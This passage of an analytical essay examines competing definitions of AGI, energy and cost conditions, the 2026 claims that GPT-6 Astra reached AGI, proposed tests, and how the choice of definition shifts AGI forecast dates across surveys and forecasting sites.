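Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, including generality, planning, memory and the ability to improve itself. He combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any quality that carries weight makes the total zero. Embodiment is optional at every level and has no weight for software-only systems.

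The scale also measures how efficiently a system improves:

$$\kappa = \frac{dC}{dR}$$

$C$ is the combined score and $R$ is the total spent on resources. If a system spends 1,000 dollars and raises its score from 0.60 to 0.63, its $\kappa$ is 0.03 per thousand dollars. Resources can include payments for online services, time on AI chips and the working time of human operators, all converted into one unit. Electricity affects the total only by adding to those costs.

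To reach AAI-2, a system must keep $\kappa$ above zero for at least a week in one field. For AAI-3, or "Baby AGI", it must reach a set minimum $\kappa$ in several fields. Full AGI must sustain that minimum across fields, match human professionals in every family of tasks, and deliver finished work at a cost competitive with that of expert teams. Chojecki's definition is therefore one of the few that a system could fail solely because it is too expensive.

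The minimum for $\kappa$ is hard to justify as a condition of AGI. Chojecki sets no value for it and leaves testers to publish one before each assessment. The minimum also becomes impossible to meet as a system approaches a perfect score. If it were 0.01 per thousand dollars, a system that scored 0.95 and improved at that rate would reach 1 after spending $5,000 and could not improve further. Chojecki recognises that scores bunch up near the maximum and offers a stretched scale for studying them, but the requirement uses the ordinary scale. A human professional who had mastered a job and stopped improving would also fail the requirement.

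About two weeks later, in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki redefined $\kappa$ as improvement over time instead of improvement per unit of resource. Under this definition, a company could double its $\kappa$ by doubling its spending, without becoming more efficient.

### Should a definition set an energy limit?

One argument for a resource limit is that a system with unlimited resources would not need to adapt, because it could store an answer to every question or try every possible solution. Wang and Bennett include limited resources in their accounts of intelligence partly for this reason.

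Djordjevic illustrates the danger of stored answers with three simple programs. Each practises a task in which one piece of information matters and another is irrelevant. The first program learns the rule, the second memorises every combination, and the third remembers only the irrelevant piece. The first two get every practice question right. In 1,000 new environments, many with extra irrelevant information, the rule learner succeeds every time and the memoriser 54% of the time. The third program never succeeds, although the minimum energy it physically requires is exactly the same as the rule learner's.

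Testing on new tasks was enough to show that the system had memorised its answers, so no energy limit was needed. Perrier's 2026 paper similarly concludes that a lookup table of stored answers saves work on the questions it contains, but that this advantage disappears as the range of questions grows.

Trying every possibility is a more serious worry because it can work on new problems, but physics limits it. A lock with 150 on-off switches has about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ settings. Even if a computer erased only one bit per setting, at Landauer's limit (the minimum energy needed to erase a bit), trying them all would take about two million times the electricity that the world's data centres are projected to use in 2026. Any real machine that matches people across a wide range of tasks must therefore use a better method.

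Another argument is that cost decides whether anyone will use a system. In some surveys, AI researchers estimate when machines will do tasks better and "more cheaply" than human workers, and an AI that costs more than the workers it could replace may change very little. But this argument supports limiting total cost, and electricity is a small part of that. Hausfather's use of Claude Code averaged about 3 kWh a day, which would cost around 50 cents at American household prices. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies pay far more for hardware than for energy.

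Energy matters more when many people use a system at once. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day, the agents would draw about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's data centres are projected to draw in 2026. Energy could therefore limit how many copies of an AGI the world can run, and so how much AGI changes the economy, but the first copy could still be an AGI.

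The main objection to a limit is that two systems with identical behaviour could get different verdicts. Perrier shows that the same program has a different ratio on an ordinary processor, a graphics chip and a neuromorphic chip, which imitates the way brain cells signal. Under a strict limit, moving the program to a more efficient chip or a building with better cooling could make it count as an AGI without changing its answers.

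This would happen often, because efficiency is improving quickly. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, which implies that the median prompt had used about 8 Wh a year earlier. A limit of 1 Wh per answer would have excluded Google's assistant in 2024 and admitted it in 2025. Some of the improvement came from changes to the models, but some came from hardware and from running the machines more efficiently.

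Someone who thinks AGI is a kind of system that includes hardware can accept these results, just as they can accept that connecting a model to a robot makes it more general. But a robot lets the model do new things, while a more efficient chip may only let it do the same things with less energy.

Setting the limit is also hard. Landauer's minimum is too low to be useful, since brains and data centres both use far more. Estimates of human energy use, which seems the natural standard, range from 0.16 to 4.3 kWh for one working day, depending on what is counted. The choice of task matters just as much. A chatbot can use less energy than a person's brain to write a short letter, while GPT-6 Astra probably used thousands of times more than a brain would to play the ARC-AGI-3 games. With a limit based on the brain, AI would pass on the letter and fail on the games, so a single verdict would again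 depend on how testers combined the tasks.

Despite these problems, testers can still publish energy use next to a system's level of ability. They could report the energy per successful task, what the measurement covers and the time taken, with training energy listed separately. A buyer choosing between System A, the more capable model in a data centre, and System D, the 100-watt robot, could then see how much more energy A uses for its extra ability, without first deciding whether either is AGI.

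## Where the threshold sits and the claims that it has been crossed

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived often agree about what current systems can do but disagree about where to set the threshold. This table lists the main candidate thresholds, roughly from easiest to hardest to meet.

| Threshold | Who holds it | What one serious weakness does to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability at any level | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig | Nothing, if the system still covers a wide range of tasks |
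| As good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Morris and colleagues ("Competent AGI") | Little, unless the weak task is compulsory |
| As good as a well-educated adult in every domain | Hendrycks and colleagues | Rules out AGI |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Depends on how much paid work needs the missing ability |
| Able to do every cognitive task people can do | Legg ("full AGI"); ARC Prize, for learning any human skill | Rules out AGI |

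The order is rough because the definitions compare machines with different groups of people. A system could match well-educated adults in every domain and still be far worse at reading X-rays than the median radiologist, who would be Morris and colleagues' point of comparison for that task. Their threshold is still easier to meet, mainly because it allows a system to fall short on some tasks.

The effect of a weakness also depends on how many tasks need the missing ability. A system might have no sense of rhythm and remember nothing from one day to the next, yet outperform people at everything else. For Hendrycks and colleagues, either gap would rule out AGI. Under OpenAI's charter, the lack of rhythm would hardly matter, because little paid work depends on it. But if 60% of paid work, by value, required remembering what happened yesterday, the memory gap alone would make the system fail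 the charter's definition.

Agüera y Arcas defends the lowest threshold by treating generality and level as separate dimensions. Musser reports his view that the first large language models were barely articulate but already general. A model must learn a lot about the world to predict the next word, so mastering language makes an unlimited range of other tasks possible. People who lose language through brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess, but Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning.

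A threshold based on breadth alone is too easy to meet, because a program that answered every question on every subject with nonsense would have the widest range possible. Anyone who holds this view therefore also needs a minimum level of performance, and has to argue about where to set it, as proponents of other thresholds do.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing that day, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Business Standard noted that OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials.

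Brockman had been more tentative in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, and he admitted that this had not happened. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might need a model that keeps learning, Brockman called the method a detail, as long as the system can learn from its users and adapt to them, even by writing notes to itself.

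"Most people's threshold" is a claim about how other people define AGI. A survey could check it, but Brockman did not cite one. He had been more specific earlier in 2026, when he described himself as "70 to 80% there". According to R&D World, he expected an AGI that would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra's results suggest it fell short of this. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests automating work with many steps. This evidence is not conclusive, because benchmark designers tend to pick difficult tasks.

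Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", and noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the city the birthplace of AGI. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who proposed the cook test, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly had one. That doesn't make his claim false, but it is a good reason to want a test, and he did not name one.

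Earlier in the year, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World. One hit app would be weak evidence of either breadth or reliability. If AGI already existed by that standard, it can't have arrived with Astra.

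### The replies

Marcus answered Huang within hours, accusing him of offering "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He argued that Astra falls below conventional definitions of AGI despite its progress in areas such as programming, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). His first notes on the model, which gleem links to in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, were warmer. In them he called Astra impressive and felt vindicated that it builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he had promoted for years. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

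Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is applying the highest threshold in the table, which requires an AGI to do everything people can do. One such failure would show that Astra doesn't meet that threshold, but it would hardly matter under a definition that requires only most tasks.

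Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions. The company has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. She objects to the charter's definition because it puts economic productivity above other things people value, such as care and ethical judgement. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, there is also no basis for concluding that Astra is not AGI, so her argument supports withholding judgement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

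Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. An AGI only has to match people, so the first complaint is not an objection to calling Astra AGI. The lack of a creative spark is an objection if the tasks an AGI must be able to do include creative ones.

The research firm Forrester agreed with Huang that AGI had arrived. In August 2025 it had defined AGI by three abilities (learning new skills, collaborating and building tools) and described four stages. Forrester judges that Astra has reached the lowest stage, "competent AGI". Astra writes its own software tools and learns within a session, but it does not retain what it learned after the session ends and is an unreliable collaborator. Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria a year in advance. But its competent AGI only has to work in one domain under close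 supervision, so the definition no longer requires generality. This stage has little in common with the level of the same name in the Levels of AGI framework.

### Astra against the proposed tests

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared the model with tests of general intelligence proposed since Turing. It concluded that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was AGI, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. The comparison separates direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which the Society found no comparable evidence, so that readers do not mistake an untested ability for a failed one.

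The AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. Astra probably does at least as well as its predecessors, but that is an inference.

Astra's clearest success on a direct test is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, which it solved almost perfectly when the software around it preserved its reasoning. It also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. These last three benchmarks have no agreed pass mark for AGI, so Astra's scores on them don't count as passing or failing a test of general intelligence.

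Some proposals on the Society's list are much more demanding than a benchmark. The Employment Test, from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, requires a machine to do the jobs people do for a living. Office benchmarks cover parts of some of those jobs, but scoring 59% on set tasks falls far short of doing a whole job.

The Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but for Astra alone it is evidence only of skill at formalising and verifying proofs.

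In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage made a bet on ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. They describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring expert ability and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. The tasks appear to be listed in that order.

| | Task | Ability required |
|---|---|---|
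| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Ordinary adult |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
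| 6 | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Most proficient |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Most proficient |
| 9 | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Most proficient |
| 10 | Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check | Most proficient |

A panel of judges will decide the bet. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Developers may adapt a system to a task within reason, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but they may not use ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware.

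Only six tasks are at the ordinary or expert level, so a system has to succeed at at least two of the hardest four to reach eight. A person who could do those six and none of the others would be remarkable but would still fall short. The test is therefore much better at confirming generality than at ruling it out. Marcus and Brundage agreed on what eight successes would show, but not that a lower score would be evidence against generality.

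In his first notes on Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. Astra's results are relevant to at least two of them. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, but those are small grid puzzles, and the bet covers almost any video game. It also formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, but the standard proposed in a note to the bet is 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

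### Placing the models of 2026 on the levels

Google DeepMind classified chatbots as Emerging AGI in 2023, and Aguilera Briones was still citing that classification in June 2026. The company's 2026 papers on cognitive profiles, by Burnell and colleagues and by Morris, Altman and colleagues, contain only hypothetical or illustrative examples.

To place Astra in the framework, testers would need to know its percentile among skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to providing this. Before launching it, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline that Astra beat on 96% of levels includes only people who completed the level, so it is a tougher standard than the median of everyone who tried. Beating it makes Astra at least Competent at learning unfamiliar puzzle games, but not necessarily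 Expert, because a system can beat the median every time without reaching the 90th percentile.

Most of Astra's other scores are percentages on a benchmark and don't show how it ranks against people. Its 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 would be above the median for skilled computer users if they typically scored 50%, but well below it if they typically scored 90%. The lack of human scores matters less in mathematics, because hardly any mathematician could solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

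The lack of human comparisons matters most for metacognitive abilities, which the framework treats as prerequisites for generality. The scores that the AGI Society lists include no human comparison for knowing when to ask for help, or for learning that lasts beyond a single session. OpenAI also ran its evaluations in research settings or through its programming interface, and warns that ChatGPT may behave differently, according to Diario TI. Morris and colleagues want benchmarks to approximate deployed performance, so the version of ChatGPT that people use might deserve a lower grade.

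Astra is probably a Competent AGI if "most" means a bare majority of cognitive tasks, but it may still be an Emerging AGI if the metacognitive tasks are required. There is too little published data to tell which level it has reached.

### A procedure for judging claims

Aguilera Briones proposes a way to judge definitions of AGI rather than a new definition. The user scores each definition on five criteria that measure how well it could settle a public dispute. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may revise the threshold.

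*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests the procedure on the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It groups definitions by what they count as an achievement and uses evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition counts | Is the claim upheld? | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes | Systems outperform the adult on many tasks |
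| Position on a scale of levels | No | No public system had reached Competent AGI |
| A profile of human cognitive abilities | No | Models had a severe weakness in storing long-term memories |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No | The best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of a private set of ARC puzzles |
| Economic value | Undecided | Evidence that AI can replace workers is missing |
| Nothing, because AGI is not a yes-or-no matter | No verdict | None would help |

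The claim sounds stronger than it is because it uses a demanding standard, "well-educated adult," but applies it only to "many" tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same standard but require it in every domain.

The 24% result no longer supports a "no" on learning, because Astra has since beaten the human baseline on a later test in the same series.

Huang's statement would not get a score, because Aguilera Briones excludes uses of the term that have no measurable content. The audit would still show that Huang sells the chips, that his company has invested in the developer, that he named nobody who could certify the claim, and that he could change what he meant by AGI whenever he liked.

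Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing the definitions, scoring them and demonstrating the procedure, and acknowledges that other people need to apply it independently. Until they do, nobody knows whether two users would give the same definition similar scores.

### Moving the goalposts

Forrester accuses sceptics of moving the goalposts for AGI towards superintelligence. Its main example is Marcus, who helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks. The dates count against this charge, because Marcus and Brundage published the tasks in December 2024, before that definition appeared and about 20 months before Astra. Forrester is right, though, that several of the tasks are far beyond almost anyone's ability. Agüera y Arcas similarly complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean something superhuman.

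People also lower thresholds. Marcus and Brundage made their test easier for a disembodied system by dropping the cooking task. Musser observes that AI researchers used to redraw the line between people and machines after each advance to keep the two apart, but that the leading AI companies now try to erase it.

Changing a test is a correction if the old one turned out to be passable without the ability it stood for. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. Testing him again with the questioner out of sight was fair, because the ability being tested was still arithmetic. Similarly, people once thought playing chess well required general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't.

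A test can also be too hard for the wrong reasons, and making it easier is then a correction. ARC-AGI-3 was arguably such a test when the software did not preserve Astra's reasoning between moves.

ARC Prize has replaced its tests as AI has improved, but they are all meant to measure the same ability. It also warned before Astra that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, so it did not invent that condition to avoid calling Astra AGI. Adding a requirement after a system passes, without explaining which human ability the old test missed, would be evasion.

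But if testers replace every test that a system passes, no result could persuade them. Walsh's challenge suggests they should stop once independent testers have searched hard for mental tasks that ordinary people find easy and the system can't do, and have repeatedly found none. It would then be difficult to justify another change as a correction.

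## How the choice of definition moves forecast dates

Forecasts of AGI range from next year to the end of the century, partly because forecasters define the term differently. To measure how much requiring a body or limiting cost delays the expected date, a survey would need to ask the same people about two definitions that differ only in that condition. The best-known pairs of questions come from a forecasting website and a survey of AI researchers, and neither pair meets that standard.

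### Weakly general and general AI

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts from the public, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one. Each requires a single system to pass four tests. The weakly general tests here come from an early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*.

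| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, including images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on a robust Winograd test (working out what a pronoun refers to) | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of exam questions |
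| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari |

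The system must also be able to explain its answers or describe what it is doing, so a developer can't meet the definition by bundling four specialised programs together.

In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, a gap of just over three years. Forecasters were very unsure of both dates. The middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

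The three-year difference may reflect more than the requirement for a body, because the general question also has a much harder conversation test. The weakly general question has obstacles of its own. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, said that models had met every weakly general condition except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the three successes to three different models, and the question requires one system to do everything. Its limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is also hard to meet for models trained on much of the internet. The remaining delay may therefore depend as much on whether anyone runs and publishes the right test as on what AI can do.

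The forecast date for weakly general AI has moved a great deal. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* gives a median of 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, then January 2026 about a year after that. By about June 2026, the Metaculus median was 23 June 2028. It then fell by almost ten months, to September 2027. That shift, within a few months, is about a quarter of the gap between the two questions' dates, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much time the extra conditions add.

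The choice of physical task matters too. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a median of mid-2032 for another question on the site, about a reliable, general household robot. That is later than the date for general AI, although the medians may come from different months. Unlike assembling a model car, which is one job with instructions, household work requires a robot to cope with whatever is in the house.

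### Every task or every occupation

Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and explains their method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The surveys ask about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions cover what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude jobs such as jury service in which being human is itself an advantage.

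Both definitions include physical work because they cover the jobs workers do, such as laying bricks and nursing patients, though neither mentions robots. Both also have a strict cost condition, so a machine that did everything very well at twice a worker's wage would not qualify.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Each person who answered one of these questions gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within five years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. These dates are not the medians of the individual answers, although people often call them medians.

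*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put full automation 122 years from 2016, or about 2138. The latest survey round took place in December 2024, but its results did not appear until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covered 1,580 respondents and probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

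| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both questions have the same body and cost conditions, so these gaps can't measure the effect of either. The gaps are also hard to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers expect to have such machines and then leave them unused for generations. Perhaps few individual researchers expect this, since the survey often gave different versions of a question to different people.

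Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not tasks, or they may have forecast when automation would be adopted, despite instructions not to. The automation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

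The answers to that request suggest that physical work was not the main cause. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. If people had been thinking mainly about physical work, they would probably have named more manual jobs, such as plumbing. A likelier explanation is that imagining a particular job reminds people of its difficulties, especially when the job is similar to their own.

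The format of a question can change the forecast even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would reach a set probability, and their answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by set years, and their answers put a 50% chance 34 years away.

The survey also shows that researchers can badly misjudge how much longer AGI would take if it required a body. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics in 27. By those estimates, adding house wiring to a test that already included such mathematics would not have delayed the forecast date. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the 2024 respondents still expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve such a problem. But OpenAI announced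 a proposed AI solution to one, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and by Todd's account AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Robots still struggled to load a dishwasher. Requiring a body would probably delay a forecast date much more now than it seemed to in 2023.

### Late dates without physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as an AI system on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

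The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Assuming that AGI will arrive makes the forecast dates earlier. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives at all, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date becomes about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

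This definition is hard to meet even without physical work, because AI must master every other occupation. Suppose that ten difficult occupations remain, and that AI has a 90% chance of mastering each of them by 2040. If the ten were independent, the chance of mastering all of them would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Progress in one office job usually helps with others, so the real figure would be higher, but it would still be below 90% unless mastering one guaranteed mastering the rest. A long list of conditions can therefore produce a late date even if no single condition is very hard. The system must also beat the best tenth of professionals, be on sale, and be judged to qualify by most of a panel of experts, who may disagree.

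The cost condition is looser than the one for HLMI. If a person charges $400 for a day's work, an AI could cost up to $2,000 for the same work and still count. Although the Institute's AGI can cost more than HLMI and needs no body, its forecast date is later than the 2042 from the 2024 survey of researchers. The definitions alone can hardly explain the later date. The two surveys also asked different people, in different ways, at different times.

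Who makes the forecast can matter as much as the definition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a group, mostly with some experience in AI, that forecast the date of HLMI as defined in Grace's surveys. Their median forecast was 2030, 12 years earlier than the date from the 2024 survey. Epoch AI thinks the definition "seemingly" includes robotics, but AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the same 2030 median and defines HLMI as being better than people at every cognitive task. A reader could therefore take the 2030 forecast to include all physical work or to exclude it.

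The Institute's panel may also have been too cautious. Its median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were three to four hours of human work. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached three hours and six minutes. Todd found that experts and superforecasters had mostly underestimated progress on such measures over the previous 18 months. But they correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far, and predicting when AI will meet a definition based on whole occupations may be more like predicting those effects than predicting benchmark results.

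### How to compare two forecasts

Writing out each forecaster's definition of AGI makes their dates easier to compare. The definition should cover which tasks the system must do, how well it must do them, whom it is compared with, and whether it must have a body or meet a cost limit.

| Forecast | Tasks | Level and reference group | Body | Cost | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Four set tests | Mostly fixed scores that a typical graduate could reach | No | No limit | 2027 |
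| General AI | Four harder tests | Mostly fixed scores | Must control a robot | No limit | 2030 |
| HLMI (2024 survey) | Every task | Better than human workers | Physical work implied | Below workers' cost | 2042 |
| Full automation (2024 survey) | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Physical work implied | Below workers' cost | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | No | Up to five times human cost | 2050 for experts, if before 2100 |

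Some forecasts can't go in the table. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich grades his predictions every year and counts one as correct only if all its conditions come true, but this one has no conditions to check.

The table also leaves out whether people must actually use the system for it to count as AGI, a requirement that can add years to a forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. Someone with the same expectations who defined AGI as AI already doing half of knowledge work would give a date of roughly 2044.

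The same thing can happen with a body and cost. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, agree on the following imaginary timeline.

- In 2029, AI does every desk task better than human workers, at ten times their cost.
- In 2032, it does those tasks for less than they cost.
- In 2036, robots do every physical task better than human workers, at three times their cost.
- In 2042, the robots are cheaper than workers too.

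Ana and Ben expect the same things to happen, but their AGI forecasts are 13 years apart because they define AGI differently. Ana counts only cognitive tasks and ignores cost, so she forecasts 2029. Ben uses the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) definition, so he forecasts 2042.

Ana's forecast would move to 2032 if her definition required AI to be cheaper than workers, and to 2036 if it required physical work but still ignored cost. Separately, these conditions add three and seven years. Together they add 13 years rather than ten, because the robots would also have to be cheap. A cost condition therefore delays the forecast more when the definition also includes physical work.

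Conversely, forecasters can give the same date for AGI while disagreeing about the technology. A third forecaster, Cara, uses Ben's definition but expects cheap, capable robots by 2029. She and Ana both forecast AGI in 2029, but their forecasts for such robots are 13 years apart. Asking all three for a date under Ben's definition would reveal the disagreement, since Ana and Ben would answer 2042 and Cara 2029.
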